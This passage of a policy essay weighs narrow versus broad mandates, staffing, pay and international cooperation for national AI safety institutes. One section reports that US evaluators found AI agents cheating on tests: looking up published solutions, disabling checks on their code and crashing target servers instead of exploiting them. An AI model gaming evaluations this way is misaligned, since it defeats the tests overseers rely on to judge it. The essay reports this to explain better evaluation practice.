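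Supporters of focus also disagree about what to give up. Ball would protect the testing of unreleased models above everything else. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the UK institute could do less of this testing, which would free staff to help build a British industry of AI assurance firms. They admit that this would need "a conscious political decision to widen its mandate". A minister deciding which team to close gets little help from the general agreement that a small institute should concentrate on its most important work.

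An institute with a narrow mandate can also miss a risk that nobody has put on its list. The use of AI to build better AI was nearly left off. In 2023 the department mentioned it only in the last sentence of its description of loss of control, as something that evaluations "may also aim to track". On 29 November 2026 the institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the passage, which Burnham read out to MPs the next day. If ministers in 2025 had kept only the risks that involve an attacker, the institute might have had no team working on the subject.

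Advocates of a narrow mandate have some replies. Araujo and colleagues suggest that an institute could publish its order of priorities and the criteria behind it, so that outsiders can see which subjects come next and challenge the order. Alexandre Variengien and Charles Martinet, in *AI Safety Institutes* (2024), raise the possibility that countries could divide testing by theme, so that a subject one institute drops would still be covered elsewhere. An institute could also keep a few people free of any fixed domain to look for new dangers. If the narrow institute set aside three of its 30 staff for this, each of its four teams would shrink from 7.5 people to 6.75, still comfortably above the minimum.

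## The case for a broad mandate

Supporters of a broad mandate think much of an institute's work serves more than one function. An engineer who finds a fault in a test, for example, has also learned what a guideline on testing should say. Dividing 30 people by the number of functions makes sense only if each function needs its own people. Araujo and colleagues call research, standards and cooperation critical to the institutes' evaluations. Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance*, report that experts at an Oxford workshop saw roles for institutes in testing models, developing standards and coordinating outside testers.

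### How research improves the tests

The 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed why testers need research. Some of Sonnet's scores differed from the comparison model's by a single challenge, and a minister can't tell from percentages alone whether a gap that small means anything.

NIST has since worked on this problem using a generalised linear mixed model, which can estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together, instead of treating all questions as interchangeable. NIST tried the method on the results of 22 frontier models on three public benchmarks. In many cases it measured the uncertainty in the scores more precisely than current techniques did. An institute that only ran tests could adopt such a method only after someone else had published it, and would have little say in which problems researchers tackled first.

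### From cheating agents to an international guideline

In December 2025, staff at the US centre reported that they had searched the logs of their past tests with an AI tool they had built, and had found agents cheating. On Cybench, agents had searched the web for published solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, where an agent must repair faults in real software, some had looked up later versions of the code or disabled the checks on their work. On an internal benchmark of known software vulnerabilities, agents had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the specified vulnerability. NIST estimated that agents succeeded by cheating in 4.8% of logs on the internal benchmark, and in 0.1% to 0.3% of logs for each kind of cheating on the two public ones. All these figures are minimums.

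According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the centre then took its coding tests offline, limited internet access in cyber tests to software installation and a list of approved websites, and rewrote unclear rules. In the process, staff found that they had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, so the scores weren't strictly comparable. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred setting. Evaluators have to agree on a common set-up to solve this problem, so an institute can't solve it by improving its own tests.

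The same month, the centre brought members of the institutes' network to San Diego to compare methods with people from industry. In January 2026 it published a draft guideline on automated tests, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* attributes partly to the centre's experience evaluating frontier models with American developers. Two weeks later the network published a list of practices its members agreed on. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says this early consensus reflected many of the centre's efforts, including the draft.

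The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first joint guideline in July, around the time of its meeting in Seoul. The guideline, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), builds on the American draft. It advises evaluators to disable internet access where a test doesn't need it and to use a language model to scan logs for cheating, and it refers them to the US centre's study for details. It also draws on British software and advice, and on a joint paper about log analysis by the British and American institutes. In less than eight months, a fault that testers found in their own logs had led to advice from ten members.

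NIST has an interest in crediting its own centre, but the network's document cites the American work directly, so the influence was real. It is harder to know whether anyone tests better as a result. The guideline is voluntary and is written for independent evaluators who use ready-made tests. The cheating happened in tests of agents, which the guideline mostly leaves to other documents. It also omits uplift studies, the subject of the US centre's next draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced in November.

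A supporter of narrow mandates could accept this whole example, because the US centre used all four functions without having to study any extra risk domains. The example is a good reason to let testers write standards and work with foreign colleagues, even though the meetings take time, but not to add fraud or bias to their list of harms.

### Harms that a short list leaves out

The argument for covering more domains is that frontier AI can serve many purposes, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out, so nobody can list in advance all the ways it might do damage. An institute may test whether a model gives help with pathogens, while companies use the same model mainly to sort job applications or summarise patients' notes. The committee's list of gaps in British policy begins with the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks,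 so ministers who fix a short list of domains now are choosing before anyone has settled those definitions.

Leaving a harm out of an institute's mandate matters more if the institute is the government's main source of technical evidence. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes institutes as a "bridge" between scientific assessment and policy. Ministers will probably hear about harms outside the mandate later, from journalists, courts or campaigners, and often without any measurements.

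The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a study of testing methods, counts a model's social impact among the things that evaluations are meant to reveal. The institute's shorter *Safety first?* (May 2024) raises the deeper objection that testers can't measure safety in isolation from use. Regulators can judge a cancer drug because they know roughly who will take it and why, and can weigh its benefits against its risks, but a general-purpose model has no such defined use. Tests of the model reveal very little about the safety of an app built on it, because the harm also depends on who uses the app and how far they rely on its answers.

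The group also complained that a small change to a product can override the model's safety features, so tests of the version lent to the institute may not apply to the version the public uses. It added that developers can train a model on the test questions or choose tests on which it does well. The group wanted UK AISI to work with sector regulators and test products where people use them, and suggested including AI tools that the government was piloting for its own staff.

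UK AISI was six months old at the time, and its later work on persuasion, flattery and productivity partly addresses the criticism. But the gap between the laboratory and ordinary use remains. In 2026, Princeton researchers commenting on the US centre's draft guideline said that AI agents' benchmark scores differed from their results in real deployments. They wanted evaluators to treat reliability as a goal in its own right, since an agent that is accurate on average may still fail unpredictably.

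### Whether an institute can measure bias

In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute judged existing tests particularly poor at assessing effects on minoritised communities. Someone needs to develop better tests, but this has not been UK AISI's job since February 2025. In *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, Thian saw the institute's new name as a shift away from reliable and ethical AI. American policy has moved in the same direction. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists tasks that include removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the agency's framework for managing AI risk.

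An institute can often measure a difference between groups without deciding whether it is acceptable. It can therefore study bias even if politicians, not scientists, should decide what counts as bias, which was Peter Kyle's reason for dropping the subject in Britain. NIST has tested face-recognition programs since 2017 and, according to Brookings, ranks them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Whether two photographs show the same person has a right answer, so testers can count the errors for each group and leave the judgement to others.

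Kyle's worry is more reasonable when a chatbot is answering questions about immigration, where people disagree about what would be fair. An institute could avoid such questions and still check, for example, whether a model gives worse medical advice when the patient's name suggests a particular ethnicity.

The American precedent shows that a state body can measure some kinds of bias, but not that the people who test models for cyberattacks should do it. NIST was testing face recognition years before it had an AI safety institute, and the Brookings article itself recommends that the institute concentrate on specific risks to national security and public safety.

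### No coordinating body in the UK

If an institute leaves a harm to other agencies, someone has to check that one of them takes it up. Nobody in Britain has that job, according to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. After ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions, the committee found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". As a result, people can suffer harm without being able to get redress.

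The committee heard about prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and face scanning in public places without consent. None of these needs a frontier model or a malicious attacker, so a test for cyber or biological misuse would miss all of them.

In October 2025 a witness complained to a parliamentary committee that the government had announced no plans to address the broad range of current AI risks, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The witness expected the promised AI bill to be too narrow to deal with the effects of systems such as ChatGPT.

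*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) calls for a single new regulator, independent and established by statute, to hear concerns about AI, monitor harms and punish wrongdoing. Computer Weekly reported that existing regulators giving evidence favoured a body that would coordinate their work over one super-regulator.

Either kind of body would need technical evidence about how AI systems fail. UK AISI could supply some of it, such as evidence on persuasion or fraud, but it would need specialists in discrimination to say much about that subject. Ministers could restore bias to the institute's remit or hire those specialists elsewhere. The committee's findings show that somebody needs to do this work, but they are weaker evidence that the institute should do it.

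### Countries without frontier developers

Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and Google DeepMind is based in London. A government elsewhere has less to offer a developer in return for early access. It may also learn little by repeating British and American tests, since a model is as good at finding software flaws in Singapore as in London. But a test in English can't establish whether the model will refuse a dangerous request in Malay or Tamil.

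The stated remit of Singapore's AI safety institute covers testing, the safe design and deployment of models, assurance about the origin of content, and governance and policy. Singapore and Japan tested whether models' guardrails work outside English, across ten languages and five categories of harm, according to *Singapore*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

Singapore has also tested finished applications, much as the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended for Britain. More than 30 companies from a range of sectors took part in a pilot that tested applications in real settings. IMDA, the media and communications authority, used lessons from the pilot to write voluntary guidelines. It also consulted more than 60 companies and worked with government specialists in cybersecurity and public technology before publishing its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and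 Reliability* (2026) in January. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* adds that IMDA planned to release matching test tools in stages through a toolkit called Moonshot.

The guidelines have had influence abroad. The network's July guideline refers to them three times, on subjects such as how to use a language model as a grader. TechNode Global reports that Singapore has also proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which builds partly on the guidelines. A country can evidently influence testing methods without having a frontier developer of its own.

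However, this only partly supports giving one institute a broad mandate. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation ran the pilot, while Singapore's safety institute sits in a university research centre. Singapore does a wide range of work but has divided it among several bodies.

India's remit is even more explicitly based on local conditions. When the government announced its institute in January 2025, it wanted research that used Indian data and suited the country's social, cultural and linguistic diversity. Projects under the same national programme cover reducing bias, protecting privacy, explaining models' decisions and auditing algorithms, which are close to the subjects Britain has dropped. They make sense for a government that expects hundreds of millions of people to encounter AI through public services and cheap phones, in languages that developers may have tested very little.

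Testing in many languages is expensive, though. India's constitution lists 22 languages, and testing five categories of harm in each would mean 110 sets of prompts, compared with 50 in the exercise with Japan. Translation software can produce the prompts, but a native speaker has to judge whether an answer is dangerous or merely odd. India's plan to spread the work across universities and research institutes should help, since no small team could employ all those speakers.

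A country that leaves cyber and biological testing to others also depends on seeing their results. Britain shares some of its findings only with allies, and India was not among the ten members the network listed in July 2026. A government that can't count on receiving secret results has a reason to keep a few specialists in severe risks, even if most of its institute works on language and deployment.

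### Wide monitoring and deep testing

An institute with 30 staff can't be expert in everything, which is the main objection to a broad mandate. It doesn't need to be if it monitors many domains lightly and tests only a few in depth. Whether this works depends mainly on how much staff time the monitoring takes.

The narrow institute of 30 people described earlier has 330 person-weeks a year to test 15 new models in two domains. The table shows the effect of adding light tests in three more domains with the same number of person-weeks. A light test still takes three person-weeks and a deep one 20. In the last row, staff run only ready-made automated tests in the three extra domains, which are assumed to take half a person-week each.

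| Plan | Person-weeks on light tests | Person-weeks left | Deep tests a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two domains only | 90 | 240 | 12 |
| Five domains, full light tests in all | 225 | 105 | 5 |
| Five domains, automated tests only in the extra three | 112.5 | 217.5 | 10 |

If the institute runs full light tests in every domain, it loses more than half of its 12 deep tests. If it runs quick automated tests in the extra domains instead, it loses two. The half-week figure is a guess, perhaps an optimistic one, because somebody must still check the results and write them up, but AI agents do more of that work each year.

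The tools for broad testing already exist. Britain's Inspect software and Singapore's Moonshot both come with many public benchmarks installed. NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or resources. In March 2026, NIST explained that the US centre distinguishes between automated tests of general capability and its national-security tests in cyber, biology and chemistry.

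Cheap automated tests have serious weaknesses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers them useful mainly as a "baseline or screening tool" alongside periodic human review. Automation favours whatever a machine can easily score, so an institute may end up measuring a convenient substitute for the harm it cares about. A model may have seen a public benchmark's questions in training, and a benchmark that every leading model passes no longer distinguishes between them. The network also wants evaluators to check a sample of automated grades against human judgements. Each extra domain therefore needs at least a part-time expert, perhaps one borrowed from a university for a few days a month.

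Governments can monitor AI without testing models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) proposed that government watch AI as closely as it watches other sectors. Two or three people could read incident reports, complaints to regulators and figures on how companies use AI. This would be more likely than any benchmark to reveal that a housing office's new software was turning away the wrong people.

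Noticing a problem is of limited use if nobody can follow it up. An institute would have to decide in advance what result in a lightly monitored domain justifies a deep test, and keep money and contacts ready to carry one out. For example, if an automated test suggests that a new model gives dangerous advice to people in a mental health crisis, cyber specialists can't investigate it properly, even if they have a month free. The institute needs a clinician it can call that week, and it needs to be willing to postpone one of its ten deep tests.

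## The case for larger institutes, and the difficulty of hiring for them

With more specialists, an institute could investigate an unexpected warning without postponing a planned test. Many people who want larger institutes think governments gave the institutes sensible duties but too few staff. The staffing figures partly support this view. The broad 30-person institute in the earlier example has only 1.5 people for each combination of function and risk domain. With 150 people it would have 7.5, as many as the narrow institute, without dropping any function or risk domain.

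The extra 120 people would not cost much by government standards. A researcher in the middle of the UK institute's pay scale costs roughly £145,000 a year, including pension contributions and employer's tax, so 120 would cost about £17 million a year. Computing power and contractors would add to the bill, but a rich country can afford it. It is less clear that an institute could find and keep 120 people who are good enough.

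### Who wants the institutes to grow

In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that voluntary cooperation and "access to talent" had made the UK institute's work possible, and that the country must protect and strengthen both. The committee added in paragraph 5 of its report that Britain needs to "retain, resource and constantly refresh" its abilities at the frontier of AI. It also warned that the government cannot manage AI safety without assembling people with the right skills.

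Keeping experienced staff can conflict with keeping skills current. A specialist who stays for ten years knows the institute well but may fall behind the field, while a recent hire from a leading company knows the latest methods but may soon go back. Most of the ten gaps that the committee lists in British policy concern missing powers rather than staff. But if ministers made incident reports compulsory and had someone verify companies' safety claims, as the committee wants, the body responsible would need many of the same experts.

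The entrepreneur Matt Clifford had given ministers similar advice in January 2025, in a plan he wrote for them. According to *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a summary by BCS, the professional body for computing, the plan recommended growing the institute so that it could expand its research on model evaluations, basic safety and societal resilience. Growth was therefore meant to broaden the institute's work as well as improve it.

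American campaigners have argued for more funding since the US institute's first year. In *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), the Center for AI Policy complained that the US, with by far the most private investment in AI, had announced less for its institute than Britain, the EU, Canada or Singapore. The announced sums covered different periods, and the group admitted that the comparison was rough. On an annual basis, American funding was "middling at best".

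Its better argument was that Congress could preserve a common objection to compulsory testing by underfunding the institute. Opponents often say that the testing methods are too immature, and improving them was part of the institute's job. The group also feared that the United States would have less say in international standards. Two years later the centre still had about $10 million a year. The Institute for Progress estimates that the centre needs $84 million, which suggests that the funding gap has widened as the work has grown.

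AI companies have their own reasons to want capable state testers. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the US institute during its first year, said in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that the White House probably had little trouble getting companies to accept voluntary testing, because it served their interests. They could say that their models had been independently tested, and an official test might help protect them from liability if a model contributed to a disaster.

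Reich often worried that people would mistake the institute for a safety certification agency, when it tested for only a few risks. A larger institute that tested in more domains would give a company's product a more convincing seal of approval, even if it didn't intend to. Companies' support for growth is therefore weak evidence that growth would make the public safer.

HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. That is twice the lab's public funding, though credits cost a company less to supply than their list price. Scientists who build their tools around two companies' models may later find it hard to do without those models.

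### What the £120 million will pay for

The Treasury announced the additional £120 million for the UK institute on 24 October 2026, a few days before the Budget. The money is for research, testing new AI systems, and developing technical standards. Developing standards was not one of the institute's original tasks, so the money supports a wider mandate as well as a larger staff.

The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million would cover, although the same announcement gave an annual figure of £10 million for a programme on AI and jobs. Over three years, the money would add £40 million a year to the institute's budget of £66 million, an increase of about 60%. Over five years, it would add £24 million a year, or 36%. With that smaller increase, the institute could still employ 100 more researchers on mid-scale salaries and have more than £9 million a year left for computing and other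 costs. The announcement set no recruitment target.

The institute will have to compete for specialists with other public bodies that the government is funding. The Treasury's package includes £60 million for a National Cyber Shield that will use AI agents, £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £100 million for the biosecurity lab. Each will need people who understand AI as well as security or biology, though some of the money will go to contractors.

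### How the pay compares

The UK's AI Security Institute publishes its full technical pay scale. The figures below come from *Misuse Red Team*, its September 2026 advertisement for researchers and engineers who attack models' safeguards. The last column applies the advertised employer pension rate of 28.97% of base salary.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total pay | Employer's pension contribution |
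|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | about £21,600 |

The allowance makes these salaries possible. The posts are outside the civil service's pay framework for digital specialists, and at the top level the allowance is nearly half of a researcher's pay. It doesn't count towards the pension, though, so a 29% pension contribution comes to only about 15% of total pay for somebody on £145,000.

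The top salary has not changed recently. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, a copy of one of the institute's 2025 advertisements, gives the same £145,000, split into a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. By September 2026 the base had risen by £5,835 and the allowance had fallen by the same amount. A new recruit at that level got a slightly better pension but no more monthly pay, while prices had risen.

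By public-sector standards the pay is still good. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, offers £96,000 to £115,000 in an October 2026 advertisement, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*. In June it offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a two-year post whose holder must be eligible for the highest level of security clearance. The AI Security Institute's lowest technical level starts well above that. The AI Security Institute will therefore probably recruit some of its new staff from universities and other public bodies, so the state as a whole will gain less expertise than the institute does.

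Managers can earn more elsewhere in government. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026) describes a job coordinating the adoption of AI across departments. The job's maximum salary is £18,000 above the top of the research scale, and the employer is the department that now hosts the institute.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute pays less than the private sector, though they don't say how much less. A fair comparison with a frontier laboratory would include shares as well as salary. A government can't offer shares, and in a fast-growing company they may be worth more than the salary.

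The institute could afford to narrow the pay gap. An extra £100,000 for each of 100 technical staff would cost £10 million a year before pension and tax. That is about 15% of its present budget, and well under half of the new money even if the new money has to last five years. But many of its researchers would then earn more than the Prime Minister. Pay rules and politics probably limit salaries more than the budget does.

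### Clearance, nationality and ways of hiring

The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page describes the hiring process for a technical post as a CV and written statement, one or two skills tests, and two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. That is not unusual for a research job, but the interviewers are mostly people whose time is already scarce. Suppose the institute wants 50 recruits and interviews ten candidates for each post, spending four staff hours on each candidate. The interviews would take 2,000 hours, more than a full year of one researcher's work.

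In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, says that the civil service's name-blind recruitment and standard panel assessments, though well meant, can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills. In AI research, the best evidence of skill is often published papers, which are difficult to judge without knowing who wrote them. Wallich also mentions rigid promotion structures, which frustrate existing staff.

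The institute has got around some of these rules by piloting "Class Approvals", which, according to Wallich, speed up hiring while keeping the interviews and oversight. Neither the British nor the American institute seems to publish how long it takes to fill a post, so it is hard to say how much time the pilot saves.

For most technical jobs, the institute can hire people from almost any country and sponsor their visas, though non-technical staff must meet the stricter civil service nationality rules. Security clearance is a bigger obstacle. The two intermediate levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting, the highest level, usually requires at least ten. A leading researcher who has just moved from San Francisco can start work, but usually can't see the most sensitive intelligence for a decade.

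Chemistry and biology are the hardest domains to staff. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised two engineering posts in its chemistry and biology team, both reserved for British nationals. Applicants would normally need five years' residence and might later need Developed Vetting. Few experienced engineers meet these conditions and also want to work with virologists on a civil service salary. In October the institute's *Current openings* still included a senior software engineer for the team, which may have been a new vacancy or one of the earlier posts, unfilled for months.

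More money could therefore tilt an institute's work towards the domains where it can hire most easily. A newly arrived foreign psychologist can start studying persuasion almost at once, while a virologist in the same position can't take one of the reserved posts. If managers have to spend a grant within a few years, they will be tempted to recruit the psychologist, even if ministers wanted the money to go to work on the risk from biological weapons.

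Institutes also hire people for short periods. The same batch of advertisements included a six-month contract, full-time or part-time, for a junior researcher on the team that studies how AI influences people. Six months is long enough for a student to help run one large experiment and see what government work is like, but it is too short for a job that requires vetting, and the student's replacement has to learn the work from the beginning.

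### Staff on loan at the early US institute

Reich was about the fifth employee of the US institute. He started in April 2024, on the same day as Paul Christiano, and left on 17 January 2025. He recalls that Congress had neither authorised nor funded the institute, which ran on what he calls "couch change" left in the Commerce Department's budget. By contrast, the CHIPS Act had paid for a sizeable semiconductor team in the same department.

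The $10 million usually given as the institute's budget could be consistent with what he said. The Center for AI Policy described it as a maximum, so it may have been permission to spend part of the department's existing funds rather than new money.

Stanford lent Reich to the government and kept paying him. He says one of his chief qualifications was that he "didn't cost the government anything". American law allows universities, foundations and other outside bodies to pay people who become full-time federal employees, which he says foreigners often find baffling. The arrangement gave the institute an experienced scholar it could not easily have afforded, and he helped launch the international network of institutes that November.

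Such loans fit the lender's timetable. Reich was on sabbatical and left after about nine months. He had seriously considered staying, but he wanted to finish other projects before he returned to teaching in September, and he was unsure what would happen to the institute under the new administration. An institute that relies on loans also tends to recruit people whose employers can spare them, and they may not be the specialists it most needs. Reich is a philosopher with no technical training, and though his policy work was useful, he could not have filled a gap in a team of cyber testers.

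Outside organizations that pay for an institute's staff may have a stake in its work. A university has little to gain from the result of a model test, but a foundation may have strong views on AI policy, and an AI company could not supply the people who test its own models. An institute that receives free staff should at least publish who pays them and what they work on.

Permanent jobs in a new institute are not very secure either. In March 2025 the Trump administration was dismissing probationary employees across the government, and Reich feared that it might wreck the institute by accident, because young organisations have many recent recruits. A sudden expansion creates the same weakness, since half the staff of an institute that doubled in size in a year would be new.

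### Dependence on a few senior people

Large institutes need managers who can tell good research from bad, and most of them have to come from research. If 150 technical staff worked in teams of eight, including the leader, the institute would need about 19 team leaders. An institute with 30 technical staff would need four. Management would take up about the same share of staff time in both, but the larger institute would have to find 15 more people who are good at both research and management. In October 2026 the UK institute listed eight openings, including an engineering lead, a workstream lead and a research director. The research director post and three others were only invitations to express interest.

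The UK institute's leadership has changed a good deal within a year. In December 2025 UK AISI named Adam Beaumont director. By November 2026 it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Its careers page now describes Geoffrey Irving as the former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director.

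Jade Leung has remained, but she has several jobs. She was already chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser when the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that she would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Her closeness to the Prime Minister helps the institute, but she presumably has less time for its research and would be very difficult to replace. The American centre has been even less stable. Stanciuc (2026) reported the departure of its director in July in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

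Whole groups can leave as well. Researchers from the UK institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, another alignment research group, helped to found a nonprofit called Resolution. It has a grant of up to $160 million, nearly twice the UK institute's annual budget. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends partly on successful hiring, which gives Resolution a financial incentive to recruit the kind of people the institute also wants.

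These are individual cases, and neither institute seems to publish a turnover rate. A research team of about 14 would lose more than a quarter of its members if four left. The same loss would disrupt an institute of 150 less, which is an argument for growth. But recruits can't quickly replace people who designed the research programme and know why earlier attempts failed.

Better pay might not have kept them. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving calls the institute his "favourite job to date" and says he is moving back to the San Francisco area for family reasons and starting a nonprofit. Many potential hires have homes, partners or former colleagues there. A British institute can't do much about that, except perhaps let some staff work from abroad.

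### Moving between the institute and the companies

The people best qualified to test frontier models have often helped to build them. The UK institute advertises that its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These recruits know where to look for problems, and companies may trust them with sensitive details. But they may have friends at the companies they test, or hope to return there. An institute that grows quickly will have more such people, because few people gain experience with the largest models anywhere else.

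Departures create a different risk, because a tester who leaves for a laboratory knows the institute's private test tasks and which attacks worked on a rival's model. A contract cannot erase that knowledge. The institute can replace its tasks after a senior tester leaves, but this takes weeks of work.

A similar conflict outside the institute caused a public dispute in Britain in 2026. Clifford, who had recommended the institute's growth and had advised the Prime Minister on AI, took a role at Anthropic but intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what would stop him sharing commercially valuable information, and whether ministers would ever consider a conflict too serious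 to handle by recusal. Three days later, Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that he had stepped down.

Recusal works less well in a small technical institute. A chair can leave the room for one decision, but if the only senior biologist has just come from OpenAI, nobody else may be able to judge OpenAI's biology results. A larger institute could have a second biologist take over. A waiting period before staff join a company whose models they have tested would also reduce the risk of conflicts of interest, but it would put off some recruits, who would have to delay taking their best-paid option as well as accept a lower salary now.

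### Why people take the jobs anyway

The UK institute has recruited well despite these difficulties. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has brought top technical talent into government while paying less than companies do, and Wallich gives much of the credit to its mission. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving described taking his first government job after leading research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He still thought technical safety work was critically important, but he believed coordination was important too and had too few people working on it. Two years later, he wrote that he had never worked anywhere so uniformly full of people who took AI seriously and wanted to make the world better.

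He chose the job and enjoyed it, so his view is favourable, and people who turned the institute down don't publish theirs. The American case is useful because staff there had good reasons to leave. Congress had not secured the institute's future, and the new administration was cutting jobs across the government. Even so, according to Reich, the vast majority of those hired under President Biden were still there in March 2025. The director and a few others had left, by their own choice as far as he knew.

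Institutes can also offer work that isn't available elsewhere. The UK institute promises pre-release access to several companies' models, ample computing power, freedom to publish, and no pressure to ship a product. A laboratory's employees see their own company's models earlier and in more detail, but they can rarely compare them with a competitor's unreleased ones. Someone who wants to know how dangerous the whole field is becoming may accept a large pay cut for the chance to make those comparisons.

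However, this attraction depends on the companies. If one withdrew its models, it would remove one of the main reasons to work at the institute. The new £120 million would still pay the salaries, but the institute would find it harder to attract the researchers it wants.

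## The case for sharing the work with other countries, agencies and contractors

An institute that can't hire enough specialists may be able to use those who work elsewhere. A foreign institute could share its test results, a health agency could lend a virologist, or a company could build a test under contract. Each institute could then concentrate on a few subjects while its government still learned about the rest. CSIS made a similar suggestion in 2024, advising the institutes' international network to use each member's advantages in expertise, capacity and funding.

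### Two institutes and two domains

Two producers can both gain from specialising even if one of them is better at everything, a result economists call comparative advantage. Suppose institutes A and B each have about 11 technical staff. Each spends 240 person-weeks a year testing models and another 240 building new tasks, half for cyber tests and half for biology tests. Institute A needs 20 person-weeks for a deep test in either domain, while institute B needs 50 for cyber and 30 for biology. Both governments want results in both domains.

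| Arrangement | Models tested in both domains each year |
|---|---|
| Each institute works alone and starts with the same important models | 6 |
| They choose different models and share the results | 9 |
| B does only biology tests; A does the cyber tests and two biology tests | 10 |
| A does only cyber and B only biology, and neither builds tasks for the other domain | 12, plus 6 extra cyber tests |

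Working alone, institute A can test six models in both domains and institute B three, but B's three will probably be among A's six. If they share results and choose different models, they cover nine. A cyber test takes B 1.7 times as long as a biology test, while A needs the same time for either. B should therefore do biology, even though A is quicker at it, but this division of work adds only one model to the total. The institutes gain more when each gives up a whole domain and stops building tasks for it.

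Giving up a domain is also the riskiest step. Institute A no longer has any biologists, so nobody there can tell whether B's results are right. If B's government stopped sharing them, A might need years to rebuild its team.

### Trust, permission and duplication

A government should rely on a partner's results only if it has good reason to trust them. A score alone is not enough, because two evaluators may set up the same test differently, as NIST found with internet access. Common guidelines help, but institute A might also keep two biologists, nearly a fifth of its technical staff, to repeat a sample of B's tests. This duplicates some work, but it may be the cheapest way to find a serious mistake.

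Institutes also need permission to share models and findings. A company that gives one institute access to an unreleased model may not have agreed to let staff in other countries use the model or read about its unfixed weaknesses. CSIS warned that institutes might face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models. Classified findings are even harder to share, because the people who need to read them must have a security clearance that the government sharing them accepts. Experts at a workshop that Ziosi and colleagues summarised in 2024 also discussed how institutes should handle classified material.

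According to the AI Security Institute's account of the network's Seoul meeting, Canada's institute argued in 2026 that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods, but should withhold chemical, biological and cyber datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. This rule is sensible for public reports. But a government that had given up its own biology testing would need some of the withheld details to judge its partner's work, so the partners would also need a private way to share them.

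Finally, partners have to agree on who does what and keep to it. After a cyberattack, a minister won't want to explain that testing models for that risk was a foreign institute's job. Institutes will therefore be tempted to test the same famous models for the same severe risks, even if they have agreed to divide the work.

### From Seoul to a network of ten

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the institutes' network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to CSIS, Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement and were potential members, but in September the US government announced that Kenya would take the last place. The members' technical experts first met in San Francisco in November.

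The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

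It still had ten members in July 2026: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They planned to agree on further advice about testing AI agents.

In 2024 CSIS thought it was too early to give the network's members specific responsibilities, since most institutes were only months old. It expected the American, British and Singaporean institutes to do more at first, while members such as Kenya and Australia made specialised contributions. Since then the network has mainly published joint tests and advice on methods. No member appears to have handed a whole risk domain to another.

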